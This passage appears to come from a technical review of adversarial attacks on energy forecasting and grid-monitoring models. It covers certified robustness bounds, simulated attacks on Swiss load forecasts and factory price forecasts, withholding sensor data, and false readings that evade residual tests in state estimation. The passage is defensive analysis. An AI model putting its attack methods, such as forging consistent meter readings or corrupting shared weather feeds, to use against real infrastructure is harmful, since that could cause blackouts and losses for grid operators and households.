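A single gradient-sign step gives exactly this answer, because the slopes of a linear model never change.

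Now suppose that the three inputs instead have independent random errors, spread uniformly within the same limits. A uniform error between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so the forecast's standard deviation is

√(0.06² + 0.03² + 0.08²) / √3 ≈ 0.060 kW.

The attack moves the forecast 2.8 times as far as that. With more inputs the gap widens. If n inputs all have weight w and budget ε, the worst shift is n·w·ε, since every change pushes the same way. Random errors partly cancel, which leaves a standard deviation of √n·w·ε/√3. The ratio is

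n·w·ε ÷ (√n·w·ε/√3) = √(3n),

which is 3 for three inputs, 8.7 for 25 and 29 for the 288 readings that feed the forecaster in the Zapopan box. Only inputs that the attacker can alter count towards n.

The ratio also affects how researchers should use noise to test a model. Heinrich and colleagues describe a stronger random baseline, in which the attacker draws noise many times and keeps the most harmful draw. With three inputs, that draw soon gets close to 0.17 kW, but with 288, a draw in which nearly all the errors push the same way is too rare for the attacker ever to see.

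Anand and Pappas give the corresponding result for a linear model that forecasts several hours at once. Such a model is a table of weights H, with a row for each forecast hour and a column for each input. If length is the square root of the sum of squared entries, a perturbation of length 1 can shift the forecast by at most H's largest singular value, and the matching singular vector is the perturbation that causes this largest shift. They trained simplified linear forecasters on a noisy sine wave, and the error under attack grew with both the length of the history and the number of steps forecast. In their theory, this growth can be exponential if the model's internal feedback amplifies signals.

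If 10,000 homes run the same three-input model and an attacker lowers every forecast by 0.17 kW, the total falls by 1.7 MW. This is about 280 times the error that independent random errors would cause in the total, which is about √10,000 × 0.060 = 6 kW. Choosing the direction in which to change each input accounts for a factor of 2.8, and shifting all the homes' forecasts in the same direction accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

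But to achieve the full 1.7 MW, the attacker would have to alter load readings in 10,000 homes. Someone who controls only a shared temperature feed can move each forecast by 0.08 kW, or 0.8 MW in total. Accidental errors in a shared feed don't cancel either, because they are the same for every home. If the feed is off by a random amount within 2 degrees, the standard deviation of the total is about 0.46 MW. The attacker therefore shifts the total only 1.7 times as far as a typical accidental error with the same maximum size. The attacker's main advantage is being able to choose the day and direction of the error.

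### Lipschitz bounds

The 0.17 kW is also the most that any permitted change can lower the forecast, so no such change can bring an unaltered forecast above 2.17 kW down to the 2 kW at which the battery charges. A proved limit of this kind is called a certified bound, or certificate.

Such an exact answer is rarely possible for neural networks. Fink and colleagues note that proving that no harmful input exists near a given one is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Most certificates therefore give bounds that are valid but wider than the true worst case.

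One approach uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K·‖δ‖ for every x and every δ. It limits how steep the model can be anywhere. A small network shows how to find one:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For the inputs (1.0, 0.4), h₁ is 0.6, h₂ is 1.4 and the output is 1.0. If each input can change by up to 0.1, each neuron can change by at most 0.2, because it adds or subtracts the two inputs without scaling them. The output weights sum to 1, so the output also changes by at most 0.2. So K = 2 when ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single input.

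The smallest valid constant is 1. Whatever the starting values of the two inputs, the output never changes by more than the larger of the two input changes. The layer-by-layer calculation gives a larger constant because it assumes that all the neurons can reach their worst cases at once. In a deeper network, this overestimate can multiply from layer to layer.

The maker calculates a Lipschitz constant once, and it holds for every input without any extra work on the device. In a critical review of certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that methods based on it can be ten times faster than randomised smoothing. But these methods suit fewer model designs and often guarantee safety only against smaller changes to the input.

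A forecasting method can be called "certified" without limiting how much an attacker can change the forecast. *GeoCert* (2026) presents certified forecasting, but its Lipschitz-type bound limits how badly a disturbed forecast can violate a set of constraints. A load forecast could satisfy every constraint and still be a kilowatt too low.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation starts with a range around the actual input and computes the resulting range after each operation. In the small network, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.

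- x₁ − x₂ is lowest at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and highest at 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.
- x₁ + x₂ is lowest at 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and highest at 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6.
- ReLU leaves both ranges as they are, since all the values are positive.
- The output therefore lies between 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2.

The output's true range is 0.9 to 1.1. Both neurons stay positive, so the output is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = x₁, and x₂ has no effect. The upper bound of 1.2 would require x₂ to be 0.3 in one neuron and 0.5 in the other at once. If a device switched at an output of 1.15, the interval bound couldn't rule out a switch, even though none is possible.

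The calculation takes about as much computation as running the model twice, once for the centres of the ranges and once for their widths. Even a small chip could do it for each forecast. Tight ranges take more work, because developers usually have to train the model with the bounds in mind, according to Cullen and colleagues.

Tighter methods, such as those in the verification tool α,β-CROWN, keep each neuron as a formula in the inputs, so that terms like x₂ can cancel. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), a user gives the tool a model, a box of inputs, a candidate set of outputs and a time limit. For the battery, the box might hold one evening's readings and everything within budget of them, and the candidate set might be all forecasts above 2 kW. The tool returns "true" if every output lies in the set, "false" if some output doesn't, or "unknown" if, for instance, the time runs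 out. Before shipping the model, a battery maker could run such checks on a workstation for thousands of recorded evenings, but not for unrecorded ones.

Models that read a series step by step, such as the LSTM, are hard to bound tightly because any excess width at one step feeds into the next. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with a memory of two numbers. At each step, the model rotates the memory and shrinks it by about 15%, then adds the new input, which may be off by up to ε. The real effect of those errors never exceeds about 4.7ε. But a rotated box only fits inside a larger upright box, so the interval bound grows by 20% a step. By their formula, it reaches 196ε for each number after 24 steps (a day of hourly readings). Tracking a disc instead of a box removes this growth in the example, because rotating a disc doesn't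 change its shape.

Xie and Alanwar show that the intervals can widen in an LSTM or a similar network called a GRU, even while the network itself damps errors. In the models they trained, the intervals became too wide to be useful after a few dozen steps. They prove that the recurrence in some newer designs, including one called minGRU, does not add to this widening, because a simplified step uses only the inputs to decide how much of the old memory to keep and never flips the memory's sign. They tested this on models that read text. If the result carries over to load data, a maker who wants certificates has a reason to consider them when choosing a network.

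### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes how the device uses the model. The device adds random noise to the inputs, runs the model, repeats this many times with fresh noise and acts on the average:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ

A small change to x moves the cloud of noisy inputs slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the average of f over the cloud can't change much, even if f itself changes sharply between nearby inputs.

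The proof needs some limit on f, because a rare but enormous output could shift the average a lot. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses the result that, for outputs between 0 and 1, moving the input a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(g) by at most r/σ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a home's forecasts always lie between 0 and 10 kW and its smoothed forecast is 2.3 kW, this guarantees that an attack of size r = 0.2σ leaves the smoothed forecast between 1.7 and 3.0 kW. That range is too wide to tell whether the battery would charge.

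Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, get tighter bounds by measuring how the model behaves under the noise. Let C be the variance of the noisy outputs and G the steepness of the smoothed model at x. Then the shift is at most

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + r·G.

For a linear model, C equals σ²G², so the first term disappears and the remaining r·G is the exact worst case. The first term grows as the model becomes less linear over the range of the noise. For a linear model at r = 2σ, using the variance alone would give a bound of 7.3√C, whereas also measuring the steepness gives the exact value, 2√C.

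Zhang and Frank tested the method on images, including a task in which the model predicts the angle of a rotated digit. On 82 digits, an attack had to be on average 3.4 times larger than the certified limit to move the predicted angle by more than 10 degrees. The true limit should lie between the certified limit and the size of the successful attack. For two digits, however, an attack succeeded inside the certified limit. The device can only estimate C and G from a finite number of runs, and the method's error margins are exact only as that number tends to infinity, so the certificates are statistical and can be wrong.

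Outliers can also distort an average, so some researchers smooth with the median instead. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) does this for anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of data and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If an attacker moves the input by up to σ, the median score stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the scores for noisy copies of the original input. The same reasoning would apply to a theft detector. If the 16th percentile is above the alarm threshold, no change of up to σ can hide the theft.

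These results use straight-line distance, whereas a box budget limits the change to each reading separately. If an attacker may change each of 24 stored loads by up to 0.1 kW, the straight-line distance can reach √24 × 0.1 = 0.49 kW, nearly five times the largest change to any single reading. The certificate has to cover that whole distance, so the device needs more noise, which usually makes the forecast less accurate.

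The main drawback is the number of runs. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy runs per input, and Zhang and Frank used 5,000 in most of their tests. Every run uses the same weights, so memory use hardly grows, and the main constraint is time. Komin and Boiko's household load forecaster takes under half a millisecond per forecast, so 5,000 runs would take under 2.5 seconds, which is acceptable for an hourly forecast. An arc detector has less than a millisecond for each prediction, so even 20 runs would have to take under 50 microseconds each. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs can be done in parallel, but a small microcontroller has to do them one after another.

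Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing with 20 runs per prediction. With one car-prediction model on data from German roundabouts, smoothing cut the average error under the weakest attack from 5.0 to 1.4 metres, but raised the average error from 0.12 to 0.34 metres when there was no attack. With another model and a different way of adding noise, smoothing lowered the error both with and without an attack. These results were measured only against particular attacks, so a different attack could cause larger errors.

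### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only attacks within its stated budget. The linear battery model's forecast provably shifts by at most 0.17 kW if the temperature reading is wrong by at most 2 degrees. Warming the thermometer by 10 degrees shifts the forecast by 0.4 kW through that input alone, but this does not contradict the proof because the change is outside the budget.

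A permitted set that limits only the size of each change leaves out shifts in time unless the limit is very large. For example, if a clock error moves a household's load curve by an hour, every reading near the evening peak changes a lot, although the curve still looks normal. Liu and colleagues therefore measure distance by dynamic time warping, which allows for shifts of a few steps between two series when comparing their values. They derive their certificate from an ordinary smoothing certificate, and it falls to zero if time shifts alone could change the readings by as much as the ordinary certificate covers.

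The time-warping certificate may often be zero for household data. For a load that is 0.5 kW except for a single hour at 3 kW, with slips of up to four steps allowed as in the paper, the formula requires the ordinary certificate to cover a distance of more than 7.5 kW before the time-warping certificate rises above zero. In tests on records from spacecraft, servers, water systems and other sources, the share of inputs with any certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%.

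A set can also be too broad. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues that adversarial perturbations are mathematical objects without physical meaning. This is a serious objection to an attack result, since the harmful input might never occur in a real house. It matters less for a certificate, because if no input in the box can make the battery charge, no physically possible input in the box can either. But an overly broad set widens the bound, and may rule out a useful certificate that a more realistic set would have given.

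Preprocessing complicates the choice of set. Fink and colleagues' model rescales each window of readings to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so changing one reading alters all the rescaled values. A box around the rescaled values includes combinations that no real readings could produce. A box around the raw readings avoids this, but the verification tool must then also handle the rescaling step. Because of these difficulties, they tested their model with attacks instead of proving a bound.

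Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate doesn't show that an input is clean. The device can only calculate the bound around the readings it received, which an attacker may already have altered. This is less of a problem if the attacker stayed within the budget. With the linear model, a received forecast of 2.3 kW then means that the unaltered forecast was at least 2.13 kW, so waiting was the right response to it. But the certificate doesn't show whether the attacker stayed within the budget. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search.

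A certified model can also be inaccurate. A forecaster that always predicts 1 kW has a perfect certified bound of zero. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on credit-card data, smoothing gave 99.9% of inputs a certificate but lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.19 to 0.003, so it detected almost nothing.

Finally, the proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one on the chip. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for exact arithmetic, not for a deployed network that rounds to 32 bits. Rounding to 8 bits is far coarser, so a manufacturer who quantises the model to 8 bits would have to certify that version and include its rounding in the calculation.

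## Simulations: attacks on forecasts of load, generation and price

Simulations measure how far particular attacks move a forecast, whereas proofs bound how far an attack can move it. Some simulations also feed the false forecast into the decision that depends on it. Most simulations concern a country, a city or an industrial plant, so their results don't apply directly to a single battery or inverter.

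### False temperatures and the Swiss grid

In 2019 Chen and colleagues studied how false load forecasts affect the operation of a power system, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used Switzerland's hourly load from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities. The load was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Three types of neural network predicted it from past load, weather and the calendar, with a MAPE of 1.5 to 1.7%.

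Altering only the temperatures, by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), raised the MAPE to between 9 and 13%, even though the attacker didn't know the networks' weights. A change of 1 °F moved some forecasts by more than 500 MW. Each attack took less than a second to compute on a laptop.

The forecasts were then used for unit commitment, in which a grid operator decides a day ahead which power stations to run, because large ones can take hours to start. Chen and colleagues simulated this for seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. Their program chose the cheapest schedule that met the forecast load and kept 3% in reserve. The next day it could adjust the output of the scheduled generators, but it couldn't start any others. If the scheduled generators couldn't meet the actual load, the program cut off some demand, which is known as load shedding.

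The attack did so much damage because it could cause forecast errors larger than the reserve. At a forecast load of 8,000 MW, the 3% reserve is 240 MW, enough to cover an ordinary error of 1.5%, or 120 MW. But the false temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. On one simulated day, this led the program to leave a 1,500 MW generator switched off, and the midday load exceeded the capacity of the other generators.

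Over ten simulated weeks, load shedding occurred on 19 days (27%) when the attacker used a surrogate and on 22 days (31%) when the attacker used queries. The scheduled generators couldn't raise their output fast enough to follow the load on 63 days with the surrogate and 60 days with queries. When the attacker raised the forecasts instead, nobody lost power, but the operator paid for generators it didn't need. On some days this added about a fifth to a normal day's spending, or four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000.

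Several features of the simulation helped the attacker. The surrogate learned from the same data as the target. The simulated operator could not correct the first forecast with a later one, call on fast-starting generators outside the schedule or import power from neighbouring countries. Chen and colleagues counted the days with load shedding but not the amount of energy lost, so a brief, small shortfall counts as much as a long one. They also did not report how often the same problems occurred with unaltered forecasts. This matters most for the 60 to 63 days on which output rose too slowly, since that might have happened on some of those days without an attack.

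The simulation also left out the limits of power lines, which the researchers expected would make the damage worse. The same group included these limits in a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which used two standard test grids with 14 and 118 connection points and a separate load forecast for each point. Some of the attackers also knew the layout of the grid and could choose which forecasts to corrupt. The attacks caused load shedding with high probability on the smaller grid, and local attacks had system-wide effects on the larger one. The Swiss result therefore can't be dismissed because the simulation left out line limits. A more serious limitation is that the operator in that simulation couldn't change plans during the day.

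### False price forecasts and flexible factories

Kortmann and Cramer reached a much milder conclusion in July 2026 about factories that move their electricity use to cheaper hours, a practice called demand response. A chlorine plant, for instance, can produce more when power is cheap, store the product and slow down when power is expensive. Planning this requires a forecast of the next day's prices.

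Kortmann and Cramer trained a network of 374,000 parameters on German day-ahead prices from 2023 and 2024, and kept November 2024 for testing. The network predicted all 24 hourly prices for the next day from the official forecasts of load, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output, plus the previous day's prices. The attacker knew the network completely and could alter every input. The researchers measured the attack budget, which is the largest change allowed to an input, in standard deviations of that input. After looking at the altered curves, they chose 0.1 as the largest change that a person might overlook, but they also tested budgets up to 0.5.

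The basic plant uses 1 MW on average, can't go below half of that, and can store three hours' worth of its product. It has to make the same total amount every day. Without an attack, a plant with 5% spare capacity saved 3.2% of its electricity costs compared with running steadily, and one with 50% saved 8.3%.

The researchers compared an untargeted attack with their "mirror attack", the targeted attack described in the theory section, which makes expensive hours look cheap. With changes of up to 0.1, plants kept about 90% or more of their savings under both attacks. With changes of 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated the savings, but the untargeted attack left more than 70% of them, even though it moved the price forecasts two to three times as far as the mirror attack did.

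A larger forecast error can do less harm than a smaller one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plant must use 2 MWh over two hours, running at between 0.5 and 1.5 MW, and the real prices are €60 and €100 per MWh. Running steadily at 1 MW would cost €160.

| Forecast prices | Error in each hour | Power used | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60, €100 | none | 1.5 MW, then 0.5 MW | €140 |
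| €110, €150 | €50 | 1.5 MW, then 0.5 MW | €140 |
| €85, €75 | €25 | 0.5 MW, then 1.5 MW | €180 |

The €50 error is harmless because it doesn't change which hour looks cheaper. In general, the plant chooses the plan with the lowest total cost Σ Pₜpₜ, where pₜ is the power it uses in hour t and Pₜ is the forecast price for that hour. Adding the same amount c to every price adds c × Σ pₜ to that total. The plant's total consumption Σ pₜ is fixed, so every plan's cost rises by the same amount and the plant still chooses the same plan.

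Kortmann and Cramer explain this geometrically. The permitted plans form a shape with flat sides and corners, and the cheapest plan lies at a corner. A false price forecast does harm only when it makes a different corner look cheapest. More flexible plants follow the forecast more closely, so a strong attack changes their plans more.

They then modelled four real industrial processes that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. The figures are for November 2024, under the mirror attack.

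| Process and average power | Savings without an attack | Extra cost at a budget of 0.1 | Extra cost at a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 15 MW | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine, 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium, 90 MW | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen, 100 MW | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the smaller budget, the attack reduced each plant's savings by 4 to 7%. At the larger one, the aluminium plant would have been better off ignoring the forecast and running steadily. The attack was less effective in summer, when plants kept some savings even at a budget of 0.5. Solar power makes summer prices fall so regularly around midday that the attacker struggled to reverse the pattern.

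The 90% figure is not a guaranteed minimum, because the mirror attack picks a false price curve by a simple rule and doesn't search for the one that would cost the plant most. Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed attack could do more damage. But few real attackers would know the network's weights. The attack is more practical than many in one respect. Su and colleagues found that earlier attacks needed to give one reading several false values, which this attacker never has to do because the German price model makes one forecast a day and uses each input only once.

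### Why the results differ

The forecasts were vulnerable in both studies, but the harm differed, mainly because the forecasts were used for different purposes. The attacker's knowledge can't explain the difference, since Kortmann and Cramer's attacker knew the model's weights, while the attacker in the Swiss study didn't and still caused load shedding.

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If a demand forecast is slightly too low, the operator uses some of the reserve, which does little harm, but once the reserve is gone the operator has to cut people off. The factory, however, will make its daily quota whatever the forecast, and a mistake costs it only the difference in price between the hour it chose and the hour it should have chosen. Its minimum power, storage and spare capacity also limit how much of its consumption it can move to the wrong hour.

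The most harmful kind of error therefore differs between the two cases. The obvious way to make a grid operator schedule too few generators is to lower the whole load forecast. Lowering the whole price forecast does not change the factory's plan, so an attacker who wants to hurt the factory has to change how the hours rank by forecast price, which is harder than shifting all the prices together.

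The two studies also measured harm differently. Chen and colleagues reported the share of days affected, 31%; the share of energy that customers lost might look less dramatic. Kortmann and Cramer's 90% is a share of the savings, which are a small part of the bill. In the hydrogen plant, the attack at the smaller budget added €40,900 to a monthly electricity cost of €7.3 million, or about 0.6%.

Finally, the attackers' budgets differed. If Swiss temperatures have a standard deviation of about 8 °C over the year, the Swiss attacker's 2.2 °C is nearly 0.3 standard deviations. That is almost three times the limit that Kortmann and Cramer considered hard to notice, although their attacker could change more kinds of input.

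*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) supports the view that the decision matters more than the size of the error. The study simulated the recovery of a local grid after a blackout. The grid splits into four microgrids, small networks that run on their own, and inverters supply all the power. Some inverters deliver a fixed output. The others set the voltage and frequency and have to absorb any difference between the planned and real load, but they can absorb only a limited change at each stage of the recovery.

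The attacker altered a few of the 288 weather values behind the load forecasts at seven points in the grid. One microgrid recovered fully. In the worst case, changing four values made the recovery fail at its second stage, and 81% of that microgrid's load stayed without power. At the first stage, the same microgrid had handled a load that differed from the plan by 21 kW. At the second stage, the load was 22 kW above the plan (2,844 kW instead of 2,822 kW), which was too much because the inverters had less room to adjust.

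An error of 22 kW in 2,844 is less than 0.8%, though, and ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than that. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecasts would be accurate without an attack. A recovery plan with so little margin would probably fail fairly often even if nobody attacked it. They propose holding more reserve at the later stages, which would help against both ordinary forecast errors and those caused by an attack.

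One false forecast can also affect some devices and not others. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studied a backdoor, a form of poisoning that makes the model give a false forecast whenever a particular pattern appears in its inputs. A backdoor isn't an evasion attack, but a false forecast has the same effect on later decisions however it was produced. In a simulated local grid with 33 connection points, the voltage-control equipment kept the same settings, but the storage system charged too little in advance and the grid had to buy power when prices were highest. The attack also badly disrupted the schedule for charging electric cars. Batteries and chargers may be more vulnerable than voltage equipment because their plans depend on comparing one hour with another.

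### Withholding inputs instead of altering them

An attacker who can't forge a message may still be able to block it. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) studied an attacker who stops some of the weather data from reaching a forecaster. They point out that this takes much less effort than altering the data, which requires the attacker to intercept each message, change it and send it on in a valid form. Missing data are also common for innocent reasons, such as a broken sensor, so a gap is less suspicious than an impossible value.

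When a reading is missing, the harm comes from the value the software substitutes for it. In the linear battery model from the section on theory, each 1 °C rise in temperature lowers the load forecast by 0.04 kW. If it is −3 °C outside, the temperature reading goes missing, and the software substitutes the annual average of 11 °C, the forecast falls by 14 × 0.04 = 0.56 kW. An attacker who raised the reading by 2 °C would lower the forecast by only 0.08 kW.

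Xu and Teng tested the idea on four years of hourly load data from a metropolitan area. Their small neural network used the date and time and six weather measurements: pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed. The attacker could block any of the six but not the date and time, which the operator can easily check. The software replaced each missing value with either zero or the average. Because the researchers had rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1, zero meant the lowest value on record.

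The attacker knew the network's weights. The network was small enough for an exact search, so Xu and Teng could find the most harmful set of measurements to block instead of relying on gradient steps. The search took about 50 milliseconds per forecast. Usually, the most harmful attack blocked three measurements, even when the attacker could block all six. Blocking more could cancel part of the effect, since some of the substitute values pushed the forecast the other way. For a few forecasts, no choice of measurements could lower the prediction.

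Blocking measurements did more damage when the missing values were replaced with zero than when they were replaced with the average. Even with averages, blocking lowered forecasts more than altering the measurements did, at every budget Xu and Teng tried. Blocking raised forecasts about as much as altering each measurement by up to a tenth of its range, and less than larger alterations did.

These results probably overstate the danger for most load forecasters, because the network used only weather and calendar data, not past load. Its error was about 6% even without an attack, compared with less than 2% for the Swiss networks. A model that also uses the last few hours of load depends less on the weather. Xu and Teng also didn't test simply reusing the last value received. For temperature, a reading from an hour ago is usually a far better substitute than an annual average, though it gets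 worse as the outage goes on.

Home devices are easy targets for this kind of attack. A household's internet connection may drop out for hours, and someone nearby might be able to jam its wireless network without breaking any encryption. However, the device can detect missing data, unlike altered data. The maker can therefore decide in advance what the battery should do when data are missing, and waiting until they return may cost very little.

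### Solar output and general-purpose forecasters

Several researchers have attacked forecasts of generation. According to Kortmann and Cramer's review, Tang and colleagues used gradient-based attacks to cause large errors in forecasts of solar intensity. Ruan and colleagues attacked solar and wind forecasts, used the results to calculate how power flows through a grid, and found high economic losses and possible instability. Yang and colleagues found that wind-speed forecasts were easiest to attack in strong winds.

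*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tested six general-purpose forecasters on eight datasets, including one of electricity use and one of solar output. Each forecaster received 128 past readings, and the attacker altered between a quarter and all of them, starting from the most recent.

The table shows the average increase in error relative to the error without an attack, so 1 means the error doubled. The researchers didn't run the gradient attack on the last two models, which convert their inputs in ways that make the gradient hard to use.

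| Model | Electricity, gradient attack | Electricity, query attack | Solar, gradient attack | Solar, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 | – | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 | – | 1.64 |

The models differed widely in how vulnerable they were. On the electricity data, the gradient attack multiplied one model's error by 28 and raised another's by less than a fifth. A manufacturer therefore can't learn much about its own forecaster from a result for a different one. All six models were more vulnerable on the solar data than on the electricity data.

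The budgets were generous, letting the attacker change each reading by 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. For a series with a standard deviation of 1, this is a quarter to a whole standard deviation, at least two and a half times the limit that Kortmann and Cramer considered hard to notice. For other series, the size of the budget relative to the readings depends on the units, because converting a load from kilowatts to watts multiplies the readings by a thousand but their variance by a million.

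The study also tested targeted attacks, including one that flips the forecast much as the mirror attack flips prices. Attacks that changed the overall shape of the forecast worked better than attacks that changed only a few hours. This puts devices that compare one hour with another at risk, because a flipped curve is the kind of error that cost the factories money. An attacker would find it harder to hide a single evening peak and leave the rest of the day unchanged.

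The forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the most recent readings, which are the ones a live attacker can still alter. Longer histories also made the attacks stronger. When the models received 512 past readings instead of 128, and the attacker altered half of them, the error under attack rose more than sevenfold. But longer histories made forecasts more accurate without an attack, so the developer has to trade accuracy against resistance to attack. Limited memory may push the maker of a small device towards a shorter history, which is safer.

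Gradient attacks usually worked better on larger models, although the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million-parameter one. Size made no consistent difference to query attacks. TinyCast, the general-purpose forecaster for microcontrollers, has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the smaller TimesFM, which puts it far below the range of sizes the study covered. The study also measured only forecast error, not how that error affects a device's decisions. A solar forecast with several times the usual error might lead a battery to leave no spare capacity for midday solar power, or it might not change what the battery does.

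### From a country to one home

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked forecasts for individual homes, which few studies do. They used two million readings, taken a minute apart, from one household and about half a million from each of 25 houses in Texas. A neural network predicted the next reading. The attacker knew the network completely and attacked only at selected moments, as described in the section on threat models.

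Choosing when to attack raised the error for the single household to as much as 2.17 times that of an attack that didn't choose its moments, and for the Texas homes to as much as 2.42 times. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measured the error only at the moments under attack and didn't report what it would have been at those moments without one, so these ratios don't show how far the attack raised the error above the forecaster's normal level.

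The reported figures suggest that the error would have been large even without the selective attack. For the single household, the simplest version of that attack produced an error of 0.253 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a budget of 0.05, and only 0.297 with three times that budget. The unselective attack's error doubled over the same range, from 0.117 to 0.237. Extending both trends back to a budget of zero gives errors of roughly 0.23 and 0.06. This crude estimate implies that most of the selective attack's error was already there, seemingly because the attacker picked moments when the forecast was bad anyway.

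This is a general difficulty with single homes, because switching on a kettle raises a household's load by a kilowatt or two but has no noticeable effect on a country's. Solar data have a similar problem. According to *SolarBoost* (2025), records from individual households and small installations are often inconsistent, incomplete or out of date, and most solar forecasting methods were developed for large solar farms.

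An attack increases a forecast's error proportionally less when the forecast is already noisy. The Swiss networks were normally wrong by about 1.5%, so an attack that added 10 percentage points made their error several times larger. If a household forecast is normally wrong by 20%, the same attack would increase its error by at most half. The 0.08 kW that a false temperature takes off the linear battery model's forecast would fall within the normal errors of a household forecaster like Komin and Boiko's, which are typically 0.211 kWh. Both the owner and a detector would therefore find it hard to tell that anything was wrong.

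Temperature may also matter less in homes than in the buildings and regions that researchers usually study. Chao and colleagues attacked forecasts for seven kinds of US building. When they altered ten weather values, the average increase in squared error was about six times as large for the commercial buildings, which included hotels and restaurants, as for the residential ones. But the residential data represented typical houses with low, medium and high consumption, and a home with electric heating would depend on the weather more than most.

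The stakes for one household are small. A family that spends €100 a month on electricity would save €8.30 if shifting its use cut its bill by the same percentage as Kortmann and Cramer's most flexible factory. An attack that took a tenth of that saving would cost the family 83 cents. A household could lose more if its tariff penalises high demand, like the one in the battery example. It could also lose less, because it may not need a price forecast. Exchanges publish day-ahead prices the day before, so a battery on a tariff that follows them can plan with the real prices.

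A battery controller can also correct an error faster than a grid operator can start a power station. If the controller measures the home's load while the battery is charging, it can stop charging as soon as the load exceeds 5 kW. The false forecast then causes a few seconds of excess demand instead of an hour. The attack in the Swiss simulation was so damaging partly because the operator had to keep the bad schedule until the next day.

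The national studies are still relevant to home devices because they show the effect of many errors in the same direction, which a corrupted temperature feed could cause in thousands of homes at once. None of these studies simulated many devices each making its own forecast from a false feed. With the invented numbers from the section on threat models, 10,000 homes would add 3 MW to demand. At that rate, it would take 800,000 homes with batteries to use up the 240 MW reserve in the Swiss example, and more than 3 million to match the 1,000 MW error that led to load shedding. A local grid has much less spare capacity, so a few thousand batteries on the same feed could matter there even if they made little difference nationally.

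## Simulations: attacks on theft detectors, load disaggregation and battery estimates

Unlike forecasters, which predict future measurements, theft detectors, appliance recognisers and battery estimators interpret existing ones. The defender can therefore also catch an attacker by comparing readings taken at different points on the same wires. These readings have to agree, so a forged reading may contradict a true one.

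### The residual test and its blind spot

A grid operator can't measure everything, and its meters make small errors. State estimation combines the available readings into one consistent picture of the grid, called the state, which usually consists of the voltage at each connection point. Many studies use a linear version:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the state and e the measurement errors. H is a matrix that gives the effect of each part of the state on each reading. The operator estimates the state by least squares, choosing the x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between z and Hx̂. The residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the square root of that sum. A residual test raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold τ.

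In an example with invented numbers, one line supplies two homes. Each home has a meter, and a third meter measures the line. The state is the two homes' loads, 2 kW and 3 kW.

| Readings the attacker alters | Home A | Home B | Supply line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 kW | 3 kW | 5 kW | 0 |
| Home A | 0.5 kW | 3 kW | 5 kW | 0.87 kW |
| Home A and the line | 0.5 kW | 3 kW | 3.5 kW | 0 |
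| Both homes | 0.5 kW | 4.5 kW | 5 kW | 0 |

If the attacker alters only home A's reading, the home readings add up to 3.5 kW while the line carries 5 kW. Least squares spreads the missing 1.5 kW equally over the three meters, so each reading differs from its fitted value by 0.5 kW. The residual is √(3 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 kW, which is above the 0.3 kW threshold and sets off the alarm. The other two forgeries leave no residual because their readings match loads that could be real.

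The same thing happens on any grid if the attacker adds a change of the form Hc, where c is a false change in the state. The fitted state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the difference between readings and fit stays as it was:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

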